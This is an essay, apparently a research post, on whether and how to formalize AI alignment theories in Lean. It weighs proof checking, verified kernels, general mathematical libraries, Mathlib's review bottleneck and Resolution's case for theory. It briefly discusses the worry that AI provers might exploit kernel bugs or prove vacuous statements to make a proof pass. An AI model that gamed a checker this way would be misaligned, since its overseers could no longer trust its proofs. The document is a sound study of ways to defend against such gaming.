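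One reason to prove theorems as well as state them is that proofs test definitions well. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November 2026 Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's AI proved it, because if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the classification's list and the theorem would be false.

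This kind of evidence is weaker for alignment theories. Mathematicians knew what the classification should be, so a wrong definition would have contradicted something they already believed. Researchers may have no such expectations about a theorem on a new kind of agent, so a prover could prove a vacuous version without anyone noticing. A team therefore needs proofs of several theorems that would fail in different ways if the definitions were wrong, like the ones in the table above.

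Proving a theorem also uncovers hidden hypotheses. It is easy to state the convergence theorem for logical inductors and forget to require a consistent deductive process. Anyone who then tries to prove it will get stuck when they need a plausible world in which the trader makes money. Likewise, if bounded cooperation had been stated formally but not proved, the statement might have kept the untested assumption behind the step that took 96,000 lines.

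Formalizing by hand can also improve the theory. Avigad and colleagues say part of the pleasure is finding that one can adjust a concept to make it more elegant or better suited to its purpose. If AI fills in the proofs later, people may never see where a definition made the work awkward. They may also get fewer reusable lemmas, because a prover that only has to finish one theorem doesn't need to prove anything in general form. Stating theorems still produces some reusable material, though. *Formal Conjectures* has 251 files of definitions and lemmas that its problems needed and Mathlib lacked, and contributors are gradually moving them into Mathlib.

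### Trusting proofs that AI writes

If AI provers fill in the proofs, someone has to decide whether to trust them. The Xena post gives four questions to ask about a Lean project. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied them to 26 Lean files behind its own web pages, checking whether each file states what the page claims, compiles, uses only the stated axioms, and passes a second kernel. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but the audit found other problems. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, eight theorems used an axiom that their pages left out, and thirteen claims on the pages went beyond what the files proved. This was a small audit by a minor site.

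A very large proof can be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Nothing in alignment theory is likely to need that much.

Added assumptions are easy to miss because `#print axioms` lists only axioms. If a theorem assumes a condition that nothing satisfies, the list still looks clean. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes a project in which some corollaries depend on a condition that nobody has shown to hold. The project labels these corollaries clearly, but an AI prover trying to finish a proof might not. Writing the statement first helps because it gives the comparator tool a trusted copy to compare against.

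Kernel bugs are a smaller risk, and Lean's developers have reduced it since the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted that proof because of a bug of its own. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

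Lawrence Paulson doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), written two days after the bug report, he said he knew of no case where a separate checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. By August 1, there was better evidence for independent checkers. An OpenAI researcher had used AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. But these bugs came from a deliberate search, so Paulson may still be right about proofs that people write in their ordinary work.

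*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now includes four additional kernels and a command that checks a project with all of them. One kernel, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both under close human supervision. The proof has to assume that a form of set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so the developers added a version in another programming language. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so running it on an alignment project would take very little time.

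Some people worry that AI systems will look for kernel bugs when a proof is too hard. As of December 2026, Breitner, the developer who supervised con-leche, had not seen any AI system do this without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Anyone who accepts proofs from strangers' AI systems should still run the extra kernels, but should spend far more time reading the statements.

### When statements are enough

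An open problem needs only a formal statement, because there is no proof to formalize yet. Appel and Kosoy's question of whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T is a good candidate. Formalizing it would give AI provers a precise target, and a suspiciously quick answer would reveal a mistake in the formal statement.

A formal statement without a proof is enough for a theorem with a long, carefully read proof and short, stable definitions, provided that nothing else depends on having a checked proof soon. The regret bounds for credal sets nearly meet these conditions. Their definitions take about a page, so a team could test the definitions with small examples and leave the proofs for later.

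For logical induction, a team should first prove the existence and convergence theorems, because together those proofs would catch all three mistakes in the table. It could then state the results on calibration and self-trust without proving them. The existence proof for reflective oracles is short, so leaving it out would save little work.

Formal statements without proofs are not enough where researchers are still choosing the definitions. The claims about tiling agents, unlike those about the agents' theories, don't yet specify exactly how an agent acts, and the full infra-Bayesian logic has no working semantics. Formalizing a statement now would fix one guess at the definitions before anyone had tried to prove anything with it.

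## Alignment theory or general mathematical libraries

Every theory described above depends on mathematics that has nothing to do with alignment. A team with three free months could write and test a definition of a logical inductor, or it could work on a library for polynomial-time computation, which logical induction needs and cryptographers could also use. Funders face the same choice between theorems about agents and general results about fixed points, probability, computability and complexity.

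### Arguments on each side

General results can serve several theories, and they keep their value if researchers abandon one of them. In a recent example from physics, Meiburg and colleagues used PhysLib, a shared Lean library for physics, to verify the generalized quantum Stein lemma, closing a logical gap in the theory of quantum hypothesis testing (Shum, 2026, *From Lecture Notes to Lean*).

General libraries also make later work easier. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) argues that textbooks should be formalized before research papers because, once the foundations exist, the effort of formalizing a paper depends mainly on its length rather than on everything it assumes. It adds that people who start with new research often write "narrow, ad hoc definitions" that suit a single theorem.

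Widely used definitions also get tested better. Anything in Mathlib has passed expert review, and if many later theorems rely on a definition, a mistake in it will probably come to light. The founders of Tau Ceti, a general Lean library written entirely by AI, expect trust in its definitions to come mostly from the theorems that people and AI systems later build on them. A Lean definition of an infradistribution might have only one user for years, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed.

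On the other hand, no standard textbook defines a logical inductor, so projects that formalize textbooks won't either. Working toward a specific alignment theorem also shows which version of a prerequisite is needed. The original paper on reflective oracles uses an infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem, so anyone formalizing its prerequisites first would have started there, but Brouwer's theorem turned out to be enough. In the bounded cooperation project, the hardest missing piece was a bound on the length of certain proofs, which no list of standard theorems would have included.

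### Who is building libraries in 2026

The other main argument against general work is that people with far more money are already doing it. Gloeckle and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used about 30,000 Claude agents to formalize a 500-page graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics. The agents proved all 340 target results in a week, writing 130,000 lines of Lean at a cost of about $100,000. The team estimates that formalizing 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks would be enough to state most modern research theorems. At the same price per book, that would cost $100 million to $1 billion, though they think better coordination alone could cut the cost by a factor of 3 to 10.

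*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to ATLAS, a library covering 26 textbooks in subjects including analysis and probability. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned 479 pages of real and convex analysis into 153,853 lines of Lean in about three weeks, although Mathlib already covered much of both subjects. Shum is formalizing a textbook on measure-theoretic probability, with 81 definitions and 127 theorems, as a companion for students.

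Barrett and colleagues introduced CSLib, a computer science library that should eventually cover computability and complexity. CSLib (2026) announced its official launch on February 20. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026) lists several developments that already use the library's shared definitions, including automata theory and algorithms with proved time bounds.

Tau Ceti started in July 2026, according to Lean's timeline. People write its roadmaps, and AI agents write and review the code. Lean Pool's *lean-pool* page listed 129 finished projects in July 2026, totaling about 900,000 lines of Lean. ArtificialTheorems, the machine-learning library by individual contributor gasstationmanager, also covers proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for reporting their true probabilities.

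Donors and governments are paying for much of the work on general mathematics. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive 10m from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko* announces a $10 million gift to Mathlib and to the nonprofit that develops Lean. Shafto's *Autoformalization and the future of math and science* describes a program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and names four companies working on AI for mathematics. A $100,000 grant would add 1% to Gerko's gift, but it could pay for most of a year's work on a small alignment theory.

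However, a large body of checked code may not be a usable library. The slides for a talk also called *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* acknowledge that ATLAS falls short of Mathlib's quality. Agents formalized most of the books separately, so the same concept may appear in several versions, and language models judged whether the Lean statements matched the text. Still, the slides report that someone has already used ATLAS to solve one of Lean's public evaluation problems. Shum thinks many textbook projects exist mainly to test AI models rather than to build a coherent library.

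Definitions caused the worst trouble in the combinatorics project. Agents working on different chapters defined the same kind of partition three times, then wrote a shared definition to replace all three, which briefly coexisted with them. They also wrote two definitions of a map whose construction takes five pages in the textbook, and both were wrong in different ways. Agents proved whatever lemmas held for the faulty definitions. When a lemma was false, they left counterexamples and comments but did not trace the problem back to the definition.

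*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* reports that experts spent about six person-months guiding and correcting agents, and that the experts themselves rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. The formalized textbook covers settled material, so an alignment theory with disputed definitions would probably need more correction per page.

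### What an early start is worth

The benefit of building something now depends on when it would otherwise have appeared. Suppose a general prerequisite would save its users 10 hours a month, while a set of alignment definitions would save theirs 2. Both would take the same effort to write and stay useful for five years. Over those 60 months, the prerequisite would save 600 hours and the definitions 120, so the prerequisite looks five times better.

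If somebody else would finish the prerequisite in six months, building it now is worth only the six months gained, or 60 hours. The definitions are worth 120 hours if nobody else would write them. But it is uncertain what other people will build and whether an alignment theory will succeed.

| Option | Assumption | Expected months gained | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | Others finish it in 6 months | 6 | 60 |
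| Prerequisite | 80% chance that others finish in 6 months, 20% that nobody does within 5 years | 16.8 | 168 |
| Definitions | Nobody else writes them | 60 | 120 |
| Definitions | Same, but a 50% chance that researchers abandon the theory before using them | 30 | 60 |

In the second row, most of the value comes from the unlikely case in which nobody else does the work. If the alignment theory is sure to last, the prerequisite is the better choice whenever the chance that nobody else will formalize it is above one in nine. A team should therefore estimate the chance that a prerequisite will still be missing in several years, as well as when it will probably arrive.

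AI-formalized collections such as Google DeepMind's Formal Papers may also compete with the alignment definitions. If an AI system would produce equally good definitions within a year, writing them now would save only 24 hours. The gain would shrink less if an expert still had to correct the AI's draft.

A project often gains less from having a prerequisite early than the prerequisite's other users do. Suppose a team won't need the prerequisite until the fifth month of its project, and someone else will finish it in the sixth. Waiting delays the team by at most one month, and may not delay it at all if the team can assume the result as an explicit hypothesis and supply the proof later.

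Even when nobody else will do the work, the team can choose to do it later. Suppose a prerequisite would save users 10 hours a month and takes 40 hours to formalize now, but would take only 10 in six months because AI tools will have improved. Waiting would save the team 30 hours, but users would lose 60, so the team should start now. If the prerequisite saved users only 4 hours a month, they would lose 24, and the team should wait. The team can't make these forecasts very far ahead. Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, has switched from yearly to six-month roadmaps because its field is changing too quickly.

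The table below applies this reasoning to some of the mathematics that alignment theories need. The last column is a judgment based on who appears to be working on each subject.

| Mathematics | Main use in alignment theory | Likely supplier | Value of building it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems | Logical induction, reflective oracles | Lean proofs exist | Almost none |
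| Basic probability and convex analysis | Infra-Bayesianism | Mathlib, textbook projects | Small |
| Polynomial-time computation | Logical induction | CSLib, Complexitylib | Moderate |
| Provability in extensions of arithmetic | Tiling agents | *Foundation* | Fairly large |
| Credal sets for learning agents | Infra-Bayesianism | Partly covered by work on program semantics | Large |

The best opportunities seem to be in the last two rows. Both subjects would remain useful even if the alignment theories that need them were abandoned, but they are too specialized for most textbook projects. Basic probability is also general mathematics, but a dozen groups may want its theorems formalized, so an alignment team would add little by joining them.

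### Who will review the code

Adding material to Mathlib requires human attention, which money cannot easily buy. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a Mathlib roadmap that identifies the review queue as the main limit on the library's growth. About 300 contributions were waiting for review, with a median wait of around two weeks, and many more were open but not ready. *Number of open PRs* (Tan, Buzzard and colleagues, 2024) reports about 1,000 open contributions in August 2024, of which about 200 were ready for review. By September 2025 the total was just under 2,000, according to Mathlib's guide for contributors.

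Two weeks is not long for a single lemma, but Mathlib prefers small contributions, and a new theory may need many that build on one another. Ten in a row would take 20 weeks at that rate, not counting revisions. Rothgang (2025), in the seminar slides *Growing mathlib*, counted 53 reviewers, only 26 of whom could give final approval.

AI has not yet removed this bottleneck. Xie and colleagues asked language models and coding agents to judge past contributions, all of which compiled, from only the code and related information. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, correctly identified 92% of the versions accepted into Mathlib but only 12% of those that were not. The second group includes versions that needed revision before acceptance, so some of the faults may have been minor. A reviewer that approves almost everything is little help, though newer models may do better.

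Mathlib allows contributors to use AI, but they must disclose it and understand all the code they submit. As of March 2026, its guide warned that AI-written code fell short of the library's standards "by a large margin". If a team sent Mathlib thousands of lines it had never read, the maintainers would lose more time than they saved.

Review time is limited, so each new contribution also delays others. When an alignment team submits a general theorem, the library therefore gains less than the theorem's full value. Reviewing other people's contributions could be a better use of an expert's time. Mathlib welcomes reviews from anyone, although a maintainer has to approve the final version.

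An alignment theorist's time may therefore be best spent on definitions that few other people could write, while an experienced Lean user could do more good by reviewing. A funder who wants more general mathematics in Mathlib should consider paying for review before paying for more code.

### Resolution's case for theory

Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026, plans to work on alignment theory at a much larger scale. Its founders are researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. It hopes to raise $100–150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

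Its founders want reasons to expect that a system that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations that nobody can safely test. They hope theory will provide some of those reasons, for instance by proving that a training method makes unsafe behavior rare given enough training and data. They plan to prove such results under assumptions about training, not for neural networks in general, and then change real training to meet those assumptions more closely.

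Resolution also values theory because it could make automated research more reliable. An AI system can suggest far more research directions than people could check, and a mathematical argument helps rule out bad ones. The founders estimate that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for this purpose, and that even an incomplete proof is worth hundreds. They still want to run experiments, because one kind of check may catch an error that the other misses.

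But the founders warn that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Researchers learn this judgment through long experience, and the founders think current AI systems have much less of it than the best people do. This supports spending human time on alignment definitions, since proofs that are easy to produce are of little use if they concern the wrong concept. It supports using Lean less strongly, because Resolution plans for AI systems to do informal mathematics at a high level.

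Resolution's interests only partly overlap with the theories compared here. It lists agent foundations and programs that read each other's code among the areas it finds exciting, but also debate, deep learning theory and ways of estimating rare failures. Several of these areas use complexity theory, and research on estimating rare failures has already produced conjectures in it. If Resolution raises the money it is seeking, more alignment researchers might use a well-tested complexity theory library than a formalization of any single theory of agents.

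### Errors that proof checking does not catch

Two of Resolution's founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped write *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a careful argument against relying on automated alignment research. The paper divides research tasks into crisp ones, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy ones, which do not. Proving a theorem is crisp, but deciding what it implies about a real system is fuzzy, and people may judge such questions badly without realizing it.

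The argument does not assume that AI systems are sabotaging the research. If developers train systems on human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people don't notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that human reviewers are not used to looking for. Later experiments expose errors like these in most sciences, but in alignment, people might not discover them until after deploying a dangerous system.

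Evidence can also mislead even when every individual result is correct. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, the probability is at least 10%. A Lean library can have the same weakness, because a hundred checked theorems about one definition of an agent all become irrelevant if the definition leaves out something important about real agents.

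Formalization helps with some errors, such as convincing but false proofs. It also forces people to write down the assumptions that several results share, which makes it easier to see how errors in those results could be correlated. But we can't use Lean or a larger Mathlib to estimate how likely a shared assumption is to be true.

A more radical view is that neither kind of formalization helps with the systems companies are building now. Resolution's founders concede that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train the most advanced models, and they expect their own theories and proofs to be "toy". Meanwhile, experiments already produce useful results without theorems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems worked on ten known problems that benchmarks or auditing tools can measure. The study did not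 test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and its results may not carry over to the fuzzy questions that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

For current language models, this view is probably right about most alignment theorems. General libraries are more directly useful because AI systems run on ordinary software that attackers can exploit, and the second part of CSLib is about proving properties of real code. But this is a reason to fund software verification, not fixed-point theorems. The case for formalizing alignment theory depends on the chance that some of it will matter for later systems, so the work makes more sense as a small investment than as a substitute for experiments.

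### Writing prerequisites that others can use

A team can avoid much of the choice by pursuing an alignment target while writing its prerequisites in general form. For example, logical induction and reflective oracles both adjust numbers between 0 and 1 until nothing pushes them further. A formalizer working only on logical induction might state this result for traders and prices. The general version mentions neither:

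```lean
theorem exists_balanced {ι : Type*}
    (T : (ι → unitInterval) → ι → ℝ) (hT : Continuous T) :
    ∃ v, ∀ i, (0 < T v i → v i = 1) ∧ (T v i < 0 → v i = 0) := by
  sorry
```

Here `T v i` is the push on coordinate i at the point v, upward if positive and downward if negative. The theorem states that there is a point where every coordinate pushed upward is already at 1 and every coordinate pushed downward is already at 0. The proof applies `cube_fixed_point`, given earlier for reflective oracles, to the map that adds the push to each coordinate and clamps the result to [0, 1].

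In logical induction, v lists the prices and T lists the shares that the strategy buys. In the theory of reflective oracles, v lists the yes-probabilities and the output probabilities of machines, and T lists each updated probability minus the old one. The theorem also gives a Nash equilibrium in any finite game with two actions per player, where v i is the probability that player i takes the first action and T v i is that action's expected payoff minus the other action's. Economists and engineers call the finite version a mixed complementarity problem, so the lemma would have users outside alignment theory.

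This generality takes almost no extra work, but in other cases it can take weeks, as it did for Ilin and Nugent. A sensible rule is to generalize when it adds very little work or when the team can name a second project that would use the result. Otherwise, the team can finish the narrow version and note in the code how to extend it.

General prerequisites don't have to make the alignment theorems harder to read. Shum connects textbook statements to Mathlib with short lemmas called bridges. For example, Mathlib's strong law of large numbers requires only pairwise independence, while many textbooks assume mutual independence. A bridge proves that mutual independence implies pairwise independence, so students can use the familiar statement.

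General definitions can also hide conditions. In Lean, the expectation of a function defaults to 0 when no finite expectation exists. Shum's first definition of variance compiled without requiring the relevant expectations to exist. An alignment project that allows unbounded payoffs could make the same mistake, so its bridges should state such conditions explicitly.

Once a prerequisite works, the team can submit it to Mathlib in small pieces and keep using its own copy until reviewers accept it. Results about computation fit better in CSLib, and results about provability fit better in *Foundation*, which the bounded cooperation project has already used. The alignment definitions are probably outside Mathlib's scope, since a criterion in its guide is whether mathematics departments normally teach or study the material, so they belong in a separate repository. When the project is finished,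 the team can offer it to Lean Pool for maintenance.

Tau Ceti offers another route for people who understand the mathematics but have little time for Lean. Its roadmaps are mostly prose, and its founders expect researchers to propose roadmaps for the foundations they need. The current roadmaps cover subjects such as partial differential equations and reductive groups, but not credal sets, complexity or provability. A researcher could write a roadmap for credal sets and leave the code to AI agents, though contributors have to pay for the agents they use. Tau Ceti won't submit the results to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors may adapt them.

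A library without human review would be a poor place for definitions that people need to trust. thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* quotes a proposal for such a library, called "merely-true", which would accept any AI-written mathematics that compiles. Whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the library would delete every file that stopped working and wait for somebody to repair it. That may be acceptable for proofs that an AI system can easily produce again, but deleting a definition could break many theorems that depend on it.
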